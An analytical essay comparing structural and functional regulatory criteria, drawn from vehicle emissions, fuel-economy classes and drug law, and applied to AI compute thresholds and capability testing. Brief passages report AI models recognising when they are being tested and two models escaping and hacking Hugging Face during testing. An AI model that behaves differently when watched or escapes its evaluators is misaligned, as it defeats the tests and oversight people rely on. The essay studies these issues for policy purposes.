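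In 2017 EPA tested two gliders at highway speed and found that they emitted 43 times as much NOx and 55 times as much particulate matter as comparable trucks from 2014 and 2015. Two trucks are a small sample, and the industry disputed the result. Fitzgerald, the largest glider maker, had paid for a study at Tennessee Tech University that reported much lower emissions, but in 2018 the university asked EPA not to use the study while the university investigated it. EPA's inspector general later concluded that the agency's own tests had "complied with standard practices", according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking.

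*Glider Kit, Engine, and Vehicle Regulations*, a report by the Congressional Research Service, describes the 2016 rule that first regulated gliders. From 2018, most gliders needed engines that met the emission standards for the year the glider was assembled. Small manufacturers that already sold gliders could still build up to 300 a year with older engines.

The next administration tried to undo the limits by changing a definition. EPA's *Repeal of Emission Requirements for Glider Vehicles, Glider Engines, and Glider Kits* (2017) proposed that a glider no longer count as a "new motor vehicle", which would have ended the limits without changing the numbers. EPA never adopted the proposal. In July 2018 it announced that it would not enforce the limit of 300, but a federal appeals court blocked that decision within two weeks and EPA withdrew it.

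The glider rule also remained in force after EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms that the limits on traditional air pollutants, including NOx and soot, still apply. The amended text in the Federal Register (2026) still makes gliders "subject to the same standards as other new vehicles" and keeps the exemption for small manufacturers, capped at 300 vehicles a year or the company's highest annual output from 2010 to 2014, whichever is lower.

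This repair replaced one structural criterion with another. The standard used to depend on the age of the engine, and now it usually depends on the date of assembly. The new criterion is much harder to engineer around, because an assembler can easily find an old engine, but a newly built truck always has a recent assembly date.

### Cars that count as light trucks

American fuel-economy rules set separate standards for cars and light trucks, and allow a truck to use more fuel than a car of the same size. When Congress created the programme in 1975, it wanted to treat vehicles for moving people differently from those for carrying cargo or driving off road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) turned that distinction into a list of physical features.

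A vehicle can qualify as a truck if it passes four of five ground-clearance tests and either has four-wheel drive or weighs more than 6,000 pounds fully loaded. Two of the tests measure the height of the body and the axles above the ground. The other three measure the angles that determine how steep an obstacle the vehicle can drive onto, over and off without scraping. A vehicle can also qualify if it has three rows of seats and the rear ones fold or come out to leave a flat floor.

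Manufacturers can meet these conditions with vehicles that most people wouldn't call trucks. In January 2004 The New York Times reported that Subaru was raising its Outback sedan and wagon so that they would count as light trucks. A crossover, which has the body of a tall car, can count as a car with two-wheel drive and as a truck with four-wheel drive, although families use both versions the same way.

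Light trucks grew from 19.3 percent of the market in 1975 to 64.7 percent, according to NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), a proposal to revise the programme. The agency says separate standards for cars and light trucks helped minivans and crossovers replace station wagons, which counted as cars. But buyers also liked tall vehicles, and NHTSA accepts that several causes contributed, so market share alone can't show how much of the change the rule caused.

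The clearance measurements are better evidence. NHTSA looked at 2024 models that qualified by passing exactly four of the five tests. Of these, 98.9 percent failed the test for approach angle, the steepest slope a vehicle can drive onto without its front end hitting it. The test requires 28 degrees, but two thirds of them had less than 20, and some had as little as 14. A low front end saves fuel on the road by reducing air resistance. It also makes the other clearances nearly useless off the road, because the front bumper hits the obstacle first.

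NHTSA concludes that manufacturers added the other clearances only to get these vehicles into the truck fleet. The figures fit that explanation but do not prove it for every model, since some buyers want a high seat or room for snow under the car. They do show that a vehicle could pass the test for off-road ability without the feature NHTSA considers most important for driving off-road.

The proposal would have dropped the axle test and required vehicles to pass all four remaining tests. It would also have stopped vehicles from qualifying by having three rows of seats, and added a score based on how much weight a vehicle can carry and tow. NHTSA calls this score performance-based because it doesn't depend on how the manufacturer achieves the result. A company could still qualify more vehicles by making a towing package standard, but those vehicles would be able to tow.

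The final rule, NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), followed on 25 September. The four clearance tests become compulsory for the off-road route from model year 2030, two years later than proposed, according to the Korean news report *美 'SUV 룰'이 바뀐다…현대차, 규제 완화 속 새 변수* (송, 2026). Carmakers had asked for more time in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Comments on NHTSA SAFE III NPRM* (2026). The government expects the present split of about 30 percent cars and 70 percent trucks to reverse.

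The label matters to Hyundai because two sport utility vehicles, the Tucson and the Santa Fe, make up about 40 percent of its American sales. Using a forecast of Hyundai's sales, NHTSA estimates that the company's required average fuel economy will rise from 34.9 miles per gallon for 2029 models to 38.5 for 2030, when the new classes take effect, and then only to 38.9 for 2031. As 송 also reports, the fine for missing a standard is now zero, so the stricter classes may change few designs for now.

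### Weight classes in Japan

Japan measured the fuel economy of each car directly but set targets that fell in steps as the car's weight rose. Under the schedule for 2010, a petrol car of 1,260 kilograms had to travel 16 kilometres on a litre, while one of 1,266 kilograms had to travel only 13. If a 1,260-kilogram car travelled 14 kilometres on a litre, its manufacturer could meet the target either by improving the engine or by adding six kilograms to the car.

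If the steps had no influence on manufacturers, the number of cars should change smoothly with weight. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, estimated that smooth distribution from cars away from the steps and found far more cars than expected just above each step, where the easier target began. When the government moved the steps, the clusters moved with them, which is hard to explain by engineering or by what buyers wanted.

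About 10 percent of vehicles were in these clusters. Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers made the affected cars about 110 kilograms heavier on average, far more than the 6 kilograms in the example, because many of those cars would otherwise have been well below the step. The extra weight makes collisions more dangerous for other people. In an earlier draft, they estimated this harm at about $1,500 per affected car and $700 million a year nationwide.

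Ito and Sallee also used a policy change from around 2009, when the government began to reward individual models that beat the fuel-economy target for their weight. A company could earn the reward by improving fuel economy, adding weight, or both. The researchers followed models through their redesigns to see which combination companies chose. This let them compare the benefits of a weight-based target with the distortion it caused.

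The added weight worked against the purpose of the rule, since a heavier car generally burns more fuel. Replacing the steps with a smooth slope would remove the clusters, because one extra kilogram would no longer make a car's target much easier. But carmakers would still have a reason to add weight as long as heavier cars had easier targets.

### A test that software could recognise

American limits on car exhaust are functional. From the mid-2000s, a typical new car could emit no more than 0.07 grams of NOx per mile over its life, regardless of how its engine worked. To check this, a technician drives the car on rollers in a laboratory for about half an hour, at a mild temperature, following a fixed schedule of speeds. The fixed schedule makes results comparable between cars and laboratories, but it also means manufacturers know in advance exactly how the car will be driven in the test.

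Volkswagen used that knowledge in diesel cars it sold from model year 2009. The cars had a defeat device, which is a component or program that makes emission controls work less well on the road than in the official test. According to EPA's September 2015 notice, the software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During a test on rollers, the wheels turn but nobody steers. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully, and at other times it switched to settings that let much more NOx through.

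Contag, Levchenko and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, recovered some of the code from the engine computers. The code checked the distance a car had covered since starting against stored curves for the official test schedules, and treated the journey as a test if the car kept to one of them. Running the controls fully all the time would have had drawbacks that customers noticed, such as higher fuel use or more frequent refills of the fluid that some of the cars used to break down NOx.

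In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements they had taken with portable instruments while driving three diesel cars. A nonprofit group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, had commissioned the work. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, met the NOx limit in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road, which showed that a diesel could do so.

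Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. Californian regulators found that emissions were still too high, and the EPA refused to approve the next year's models until the company explained why. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the deceptive software, including roughly 590,000 in the United States. In 2016 the company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to buy back or repair most of the American cars, compensate owners and fund cleaner transport. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

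A Jetta with this software was equivalent to a clean car only on the test cycle. This is the weakest grade of equivalence, and it ended as soon as somebody tried other conditions. The fault lay in the range of conditions that regulators tested. Limiting emissions was the right criterion, and the same criterion exposed the cars once researchers applied it on the road. (Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test.)

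Wider testing would not have solved the problem with gliders, because the emission standard depended on a structural criterion, the age of the engine. Even if EPA had measured a glider on the road emitting 43 times the NOx of a modern truck, the glider would still have been legal before the 2016 rule took effect. Crossovers were also classified by structure, so no measurement of fuel use could have shown that they belonged among the cars.

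### The diesel settlement of 1998

In October 1998, the US government had already reached settlements over similar software with seven makers of heavy diesel engines: Caterpillar, Cummins, Detroit Diesel, Mack, Navistar, Renault and Volvo. The government said they had sold 1.3 million engines whose software changed the timing of fuel injection during steady highway driving. This saved fuel but raised NOx to as much as three times the limit. The official test included little steady cruising, so the engines passed. The companies denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $83.4 million in penalties and spend far more on cleaner engines, about $1 billion in total.

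In the settlement, the companies also accepted limits across a wider range of engine speeds and loads, where emissions could generally not exceed 1.25 times the ordinary standard. EPA later made such limits part of its rules for all heavy diesel engines. These limits excluded so many conditions, such as low speeds and cold exhaust, that EPA eventually found they applied to less than a tenth of typical driving time. In 2022 it adopted replacement limits for engines from model year 2027, which cover nearly all normal operation, including idling and slow traffic.

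These limits applied only to heavy engines. For passenger cars, regulators added laboratory test schedules with air conditioning and harder acceleration, but they still published each schedule in advance. Volkswagen's software appeared in passenger cars ten years after the settlement.

### Taking the test to the road

Other carmakers also sold diesels that polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British government tested a range of popular models and found no similar test-detecting software in other companies' cars. But diesels approved under Euro 6, then the newest European standard, emitted an average of about 500 milligrams of NOx per kilometre on the road, against a laboratory limit of 80. Engineers had tuned the cars to the test conditions, and the emission controls did less outside them. Banning test-detecting software would therefore have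 removed only part of the gap between laboratory and road emissions.

The European Union added road tests to the approval of new models. A technician attaches portable instruments to the car and drives it for 90 to 120 minutes in town, in the country and on a motorway. Traffic and weather vary, so the car's computer can't match the journey to a stored schedule. The rules allow emissions up to the laboratory limit multiplied by a conformity factor, which was meant to give manufacturers time to adapt and to allow for errors in the portable instruments.

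| New diesel car types approved from | Conformity factor | NOx allowed on the road, mg/km |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 2017 | No binding road limit | No binding road limit |
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

The German motoring club ADAC found in its own tests that diesels approved under the first binding road limit emitted on average 76 percent less NOx than earlier Euro 6 models and 85 percent less than Euro 5 models. The laboratory limit for Euro 6 diesels had stayed at 80 milligrams, so the improvement over earlier Euro 6 cars most likely came from the wider range of test conditions.

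The official test still does not cover temperatures below −7 °C, and between 0 °C and −7 °C the tester divides the measured emissions by 1.6. A diesel that emits 130 milligrams per kilometre at −5 °C therefore counts as emitting 81 and passes even the latest limit in the table.

Manufacturers have also used software that reduces emission controls at certain temperatures. Recirculating exhaust gas lowers NOx, but after the scandal Volkswagen updated many of its European cars with software that did this fully only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 °C. The company argued that the limit protected the engine, a justification European law allowed in some circumstances. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a "thermal window" is an illegal defeat device if it would reduce emission controls for most of the year under normal driving conditions. Much of Europe is cooler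 than 15 °C for most of the year. Although the rule was functional, its exception for engine protection had left manufacturers room to decide when to reduce emission controls.

The newest European standard, Euro 7, applies to new types of car from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars a year later. It keeps the NOx limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre for diesels but requires each car to monitor its own emissions while its owner drives it. This extends measurement to journeys that officials would not have thought to test, although regulators will have to make sure manufacturers don't tamper with the monitor.

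### Disclosure and unannounced tests

In September 2015 EPA told manufacturers that it might test their cars in any conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to meet, without saying which. American regulators did not set a numerical road limit for cars like the European one. Manufacturers can't tune a car to a test schedule they don't know, but honest companies are also less certain about what their cars must do to pass.

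The European Union added retests of cars already on sale. Since September 2020, national authorities have had to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations, though only some of these checks concern emissions. The European Commission can also run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. Retesting makes it riskier for a manufacturer to prepare a special car for approval and then sell a different one.

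Regulators also ask to see the software's logic. American manufacturers must describe every auxiliary emission control device, meaning any part or program that adjusts the emission controls in response to conditions such as temperature or speed. The heavy-vehicle rules, as published in the Federal Register in February 2026, keep this requirement and make companies list devices separately if they "modulate or activate differently from each other". European rules have required a similar description since 2016. Examiners can search these descriptions for suspicious conditions, such as a control that switches off after half an hour, and design a test around them.

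The American duty to disclose existed before the Volkswagen scandal, but Volkswagen did not disclose its software. A disclosure requirement cannot expose a company that lies unless someone also tests the vehicle. It does make prosecution easier, because failing to describe a program is an offence even if the company claims the program had a legitimate purpose.

A later case against Cummins, one of the seven companies in the 1998 settlement, involved both parts of the duty. The US government accused it of putting defeat devices in the engines of about 630,000 Ram pickup trucks from model years 2013 to 2019, and of failing to disclose auxiliary devices in about 330,000 later trucks. Cummins admitted no wrongdoing but agreed in December 2023 to pay a civil penalty of $1.675 billion, twenty times the seven companies' combined penalties in 1998.

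## The case for functional criteria, premise by premise

The A800 chip, the glider and the crossover all complied with structural rules while doing much of what those rules existed to limit. An obvious response is to write rules about what a thing does. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The purpose of the rule concerns what a system does.
2. Engineers can build, at acceptable cost, a system that has the function but lacks the structural feature.
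3. Developers will build it, whether to avoid the rule or for some other reason.
4. Regulators can measure the function when the rule requires it, and functional tests fail less badly than structural ones.

The conclusion is that the criterion should be functional. Premises 2 and 3 explain why a structural criterion stops working, but they don't establish that a functional one would do better. That depends on premise 4, which is the hardest to defend.

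### Who makes the argument

The best-known version in AI law comes from Newsom (2024), the governor who vetoed California's SB 1047. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* warned that a bill aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He gave no example of such a model. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

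The law he signed a year later still selects models by compute, with risk assessed afterwards. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they review risk assessments before releasing a frontier model or using it extensively inside the company.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made the case more fully in August 2026 in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. It argues that more efficient training, distillation and more computation at inference can mean that models with identical capabilities fall under different rules. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

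Lawmakers have mostly resisted. Illinois's SB 315 and a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, both use California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI takes a middle position. It would keep compute as one input and add benchmarks and expert testing, because it expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute. Before any of these laws, Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether there is any amount of compute at which a model's risks change.

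### Whether function is the target

For laws about catastrophic misuse, the first premise is hard to deny. Nobody would worry about a model trained with 10^26 operations if it could only play chess. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* treats the correct technical definition of "frontier" as secondary and says policy should capture the most concerning capabilities without hampering development.

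But "what a system does" can mean what it is able to do or what people use it for. Newsom's message mixes the two. He faulted SB 1047 for ignoring whether a system is used in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, all of which concern use. His description would cover a modest program that ranks patients in an emergency room but not an extremely capable model that nobody has released.

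Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that if developers are allowed to build unsafe systems, a later restriction on using them can't be enforced against users, let alone against the systems themselves. This reply is strong for catastrophic misuse, since someone planning an attack will ignore the restriction. A law about catastrophe therefore needs a criterion based on what a system can do. The reply is weaker for a hospital or an employer, which a regulator can identify, inspect and fine.

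A rule can define ability relative to other models or by a fixed standard. The Center for Data Innovation approves of Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A relative definition keeps the category small as the technology improves. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded California's threshold. The Center cites Epoch AI projections that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, and regards this growth as a defect in the threshold.

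A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is no less dangerous after 50 better models have come out, but a relative definition could release it from regulation. The Center wants a definition that is based on dangerous capabilities and covers few models, but no definition can do both if dangerous capabilities become common.

Rules on AI consciousness raise a more basic problem for the first premise, because experience may depend on physical feedback. If it does, these rules need to target structure, and a functional criterion would protect systems that feel nothing. The unfolding argument is meant to rule out theories that tie experience to feedback, but its critics reject its restriction on what counts as evidence. A regulator concerned with welfare therefore can't take the first premise for granted.

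### The cheap copy and the expensive original

For a single model, the evidence for the second premise is good. Besides distillation, the Center for Data Innovation lists pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little, and sparse upcycling, which turns a dense model into a mixture of experts. Reasoning training can also improve a model a great deal for the compute it uses. DeepSeek's R1-Zero solved 10 percent of the 2024 AIME problems when its reinforcement learning began and 71 percent after 8,000 steps. Epoch AI estimates that this training took a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

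All these methods need a trained model to start from. Epoch AI points out that even reasoning training works only on a strong base model. For a company with no model, the total compute needed to make a low-compute copy includes the compute used to train the original. A compute threshold that covers the original model is still useful, because the regulator knows that model exists and can have someone examine it.

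That protection disappears if the original is in another country or its developer has published its parameters. The copy is then cheap for everyone except the original developer. Better algorithms also reduce the cost, even when there is no original to copy. So the second premise is true, but the objection to it shows that neither counting the student's own compute nor testing its abilities would reveal where those abilities came from.

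### What avoidance costs

A developer who redesigns a model to avoid a threshold usually gives something up. Cutting a planned run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations to just under 10^26 would make little difference, but by Kaplan and colleagues' scaling relation, cutting a run of 5 × 10^26 to the same size would raise the model's loss by about 8 percent. If better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, the developer would need about 21 months of algorithmic progress to make up the difference. Few companies would fall that far behind their competitors to avoid publishing a safety framework.

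Deliberate avoidance is therefore most likely just above a threshold. It is also more likely when the rule burdens the company more. Nvidia gave up 85 percent of the H100's processing power to make the H20, because the alternative was losing most of its Chinese data-centre business. The duties in California's SB 53 are light by comparison. Developers would have much more reason to redesign if a future law required a licence to train or let officials block a release.

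The third premise, however, doesn't require developers to be trying to avoid a rule, which makes it much easier to defend. It is true of AI models mainly because developers benefit from efficiency. Hyperdimensional observes that startups, universities and most Chinese developers already economise because they are short of compute, and that they make many of their improvements freely available. Companies with plenty of compute economise too. According to McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train.

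### Measuring what a model can do

The fourth premise requires a measurement at the right time. Some duties, such as publishing a report before release, can wait until training is over. But a developer has to protect a model's parameters from theft as soon as they are worth stealing, which may be weeks before anyone has finished testing what the model can do. A compute threshold can apply before training begins.

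Developers can test unfinished versions, but this only partly solves the problem. R1-Zero gained its mathematical ability in the last stage of training, so an earlier test would have badly underestimated it. Testing can also be dangerous. The two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped while the company was testing them, so duties that began only after testing would have come too late.

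The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. Suppose a tester asks a model to carry out a dangerous task 100 times and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the success rate is below about 3 percent. At 3 percent, a user who made 100 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Epoch AI's comparison of o3 with and without tools suggests that a user with better tools than the tester's would have a higher chance.

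A law based on capability would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the budget allowed in testing, because otherwise two competent laboratories could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. But those details would also tell developers exactly which conditions to prepare for. The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, adds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

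A tester also needs to know what to look for. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has observed in existing ones. A test for help with biological weapons would not reveal an unfamiliar danger, but a compute threshold can select a model for study without naming a danger. This is probably the best reason to keep a structural criterion even where good tests exist.

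Knowledge of the dangers has changed quickly. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues write that within a year of SB 53's passage, hypothetical risks became documented concerns, including models that found and exploited unknown software flaws. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait leave people exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. A legislature that wrote capability tests into a statute today would face the same dilemma, because the tests could go out of date as easily as a compute threshold.

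### Performance standards and design standards

The second half of the fourth premise is that functional tests fail less badly. Lawyers and economists have debated a similar claim for decades. A design standard specifies how a company must do something, while a performance standard sets a result and lets the company choose the method. Coglianese's *NAS Regulatory Design Presentation* gives the example of a prescriptive rule that requires a warning sign in certain colours. An emission limit is a performance standard.

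American governments have long officially preferred performance standards. In a 2011 order on regulation, President Obama told agencies to use them whenever feasible, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours flexible regulation, says well-crafted performance standards are often more effective and efficient because companies can look for the cheapest way to comply. It also notes that few rules are purely functional or purely structural.

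The evidence for preferring performance-based rules is thin. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) found that there was little empirical work and that the reasons for the preference "remain largely theoretical and conjectural". Coglianese argues that such rules can work poorly, especially when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. He concludes that regulators should compare them with the alternatives case by case, rather than avoid them.

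His shorter essay *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) describes what tends to go wrong. Some companies cheat, as Volkswagen did for seven years. Others meet the test in whatever way suits them and neglect its purpose. Regulators may also measure one goal and forget another. American rules once required medicine bottles that children could not open. Many adults also struggled to open them, so they left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. The first air-bag tests used dummies the size of an average man, and the resulting air bags endangered children and smaller adults.

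A capability test for AI could go wrong in the same way. If a law covered every model that gave useful answers to a set of questions about pathogens, a developer could avoid the law by training the model to refuse all questions about infectious disease. Doctors would lose a useful tool, and anyone who got around the refusals might still be able to extract the knowledge.

Coglianese's warning about measurement applies even more strongly to a criterion than to a standard. An emission limit applies to a known group, new cars, and regulators measure only those cars. A functional criterion determines what belongs to the group, so somebody has to measure every candidate, including those that turn out to be exempt. Defenders of compute thresholds make the same point about the cost of testing every model.

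In the chip and emissions cases, the functional rule's failure was harder to detect but easier to repair. Nvidia announced the A800 openly and officials could read its specifications, but the government had to rewrite the chip rule. Volkswagen's deception stayed hidden for years. Once researchers tested the cars on the road, the existing emission limit was enough to show that they broke the rules, so the emission rule needed better tests rather than a rewrite. Failures of compute thresholds may be hard both to detect and to repair, since a model's training compute isn't visible from outside and only a new law or regulation can change the threshold.

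### Selling a slightly different molecule

Drug law comes closest to a natural experiment, because governments have applied structural and functional criteria in turn to the same problem. Governments have traditionally listed banned substances by chemical name. A chemist can then alter a molecule slightly so that it is no longer on the list but has a similar effect. In April 2010 Britain banned the stimulant mephedrone along with a family of related molecules. Shops were soon selling naphyrone, another stimulant, which fell just outside the definition of the family, and the government had to ban it separately in July.

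The United States had tried a broader approach in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. Under the Act, courts treat an analogue of a drug on either of the two strictest lists as though it were on the strictest list, if someone intends it for human consumption. The definition of an analogue has three parts: a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug, a substantially similar or greater effect on the central nervous system, and a particular person's claim or intention that it has such an effect.

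The word "or" joins the three parts, which could mean that a similar effect is enough. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), however, the government accepted that it had to prove a similar structure as well as a similar effect, whether real, claimed or intended. The Supreme Court assumed this without deciding it. On that reading, a drug with the same effect as heroin but an unrelated structure is not an analogue.

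Stephen McFadden sold powders known as bath salts to a video shop in Virginia for $15 a gram, and the shop resold them for $30 to $70. According to the opinion, as FindLaw reproduces it, he compared them to cocaine and crystal meth. Some of his labels read "not for human consumption", or stated that the product contained none of a list of controlled drugs or their analogues. The powders were a way around a structural rule, and the labels were meant to defeat the functional one.

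The trial judge told the jury that it could convict McFadden if he had knowingly distributed a substance with the relevant effects and intended people to consume it. The Supreme Court held that the government also had to prove he knew it was a controlled substance. Prosecutors can show either that a seller knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know which substance it was, or that he knew the features that make it an analogue. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the faulty instruction had made any difference. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015) says the ruling could make it harder to convict people who sell modified drugs.

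McFadden also argued that the Act would be unconstitutionally vague unless the Court accepted his interpretation. The argument has some force because the Act has no scale for chemical similarity, and experts can disagree about whether two molecules are "substantially" alike. The Court answered that the Act's knowledge requirement was clear, and that such a requirement reduces vagueness anyway. A seller who knows that a substance is controlled can hardly complain of being surprised. The knowledge requirement makes the law fairer, but it also gives prosecutors one more thing to prove.

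An AI law that punished developers for knowingly releasing a dangerous model would raise the same difficulty. A developer that had avoided testing its model could say it didn't know what the model could do, so the law would also have to require testing.

### Banning an effect

Britain went further with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016. It banned the supply of any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Similarity to a listed drug no longer mattered. This definition would have covered coffee and wine, so the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines. One of its aims was to end the "cat and mouse" game in which sellers answered each ban with a new molecule.

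Prosecutors still had to prove the psychoactive effect, and the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) explains how. A forensic laboratory matches the seized substance to a reference sample, and an expert presents the results of earlier tests on that compound. If nobody has tested the compound, someone commissions tests and submits the relevant statements before the police decide whether to pursue a prosecution. The tests are done in vitro, on biological material in a laboratory, because nobody can give an unknown drug to volunteers.

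The Act therefore has a functional criterion, but its enforcement relies on a laboratory reaction as a proxy for an effect on a person. Several defendants argued that such tests were insufficient proof for synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis. Others argued that nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, was not psychoactive or was an exempt medicine. The courts ruled against the defendants in every case the review describes.

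| Measure | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 16–59 who had used the new substances in the past year, England and Wales | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Same, aged 16–24 | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Users who last obtained them from a shop | 25% | 13% (includes nitrous oxide) |
| Different new substances in samples sent to a Welsh testing service | 128 | 73, from 16% fewer samples |
| Substances that a government programme identified in Britain for the first time that year | 8 | 8 |

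Six months after the Act took effect, police reported that 31 specialist shops had closed and 332 retailers had stopped selling these drugs. In its review, the Home Office concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. Transform, a group that campaigns for drug reform, used the same review in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018) to argue that the Act had largely failed, noting that street dealers had taken over the trade and new drugs continued to appear.

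Both accounts are accurate, but they judge the Act by different aims. Its legal definition worked, since the review reports no seller who escaped the Act by changing a molecule. But the Act did not stop chemists from developing new molecules. The Home Office suggests two reasons. The market is global, so a new molecule may still be legal somewhere else. The older law on listed drugs also carries heavier penalties, which gives sellers a reason to sell unlisted drugs even in Britain. In 2017 the average prison sentence for supplying a substance under the new Act was 8 months, compared with 15 to 45 months for producing or supplying listed drugs.

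The fall in use is harder to attribute to the definition. Police and local officials had closed dozens of shops before the Act took effect, and there was no comparable region without the ban. The same functional criterion covered nitrous oxide, yet about as many people used it in 2016/17 as in 2013/14.

The government also kept listing drugs by structure. It moved a large group of synthetic cannabinoids from the new Act to the older one in December 2016, and another 29 drugs in June 2017. Listing allowed longer sentences and made possession an offence outside prison as well. The functional ban covered new substances until officials knew enough about them to list them.

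### Back to structure

American drug enforcers also came to prefer structural criteria. Chemists can make many variants of fentanyl, a very strong opioid. Until 2018, prosecutors could treat an unlisted variant only as an analogue, if at all. The Drug Enforcement Administration has said this may be less effective than listing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). In February 2018 the agency temporarily banned fentanyl-related substances as a class, and in July 2025 Congress made the ban permanent.

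The U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) defines the class by five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule. One is replacing a particular ring of atoms with any other single ring. Another is replacing the propionyl group, at one end of the molecule, with another group of the same chemical type. A substance belongs to the class if one or more of these changes would turn fentanyl into it. The class contains thousands of molecules, including some that nobody has yet sold. A prosecutor can prove that a substance belongs to the class from its chemical structure alone, without evidence of how it affects the nervous system.

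This definition is much harder to avoid than a list of names, but critics say it is both too broad and too narrow. Nobody knows what many of the molecules do, so the class may include harmless or medically useful ones. It also leaves out opioids with a different structure, such as the nitazenes, some of which are stronger than fentanyl. A bill introduced in 2019, which Congress did not pass, would have used a more functional definition, covering drugs that activate the mu opioid receptor, through which opioids relieve pain and suppress breathing. That definition would have included morphine, an established medicine.

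American lawmakers returned to structural criteria for drugs largely because structure is easier to prove than function. The comparison is different for AI models. A chemist can determine a drug's structure from a seized sample, but nobody can reliably work out a model's training compute from its finished parameters. Function is easier to test in a model than in a drug, since an evaluator can run the model thousands of times without risking a volunteer's health. But unlike a drug, a model can gain new capabilities when a user connects it to the internet, and it can detect that it is being tested, which makes test results less reliable.

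Britain could ban every psychoactive substance, with listed exceptions, because it regarded few of the rest as having a legitimate use. An AI law can't ban or burden every model that can answer some biology questions or write code, because most people use those abilities for ordinary purposes. Lawmakers would have to say how much ability is too much, and compared with what. They would face the difficulty American courts have had with "substantially similar" unless they agreed on a test and a passing score.

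## Rules that combine structure, function and origin

Lawmakers can keep a compute threshold and add a way to correct its errors. The correction may depend on what a model can do, which model it came from, why its developer designed it that way, or who the developer is. Legislators and courts have tried all four, some in AI law and others in older fields such as patents and tax.

### A presumption open to challenge

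Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but Article 52 lets the provider rebut the presumption. When it notifies the European Commission of the model, the provider may argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. For example, if a company uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that performs poorly, test scores far below those of the leading models would support its case. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

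The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which cover both structure (parameters, training data and compute) and function (benchmark results, autonomy, the ability to learn new tasks and the tools the model has access to). The criteria also include the number of users, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation if it has new reasons.

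On paper, this covers every redesign discussed so far. The Commission could designate a distilled student for its test scores or a small model for what it does with tools. By the end of 2025, however, it had not announced that it had designated any model below 10^25 FLOP, and it could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

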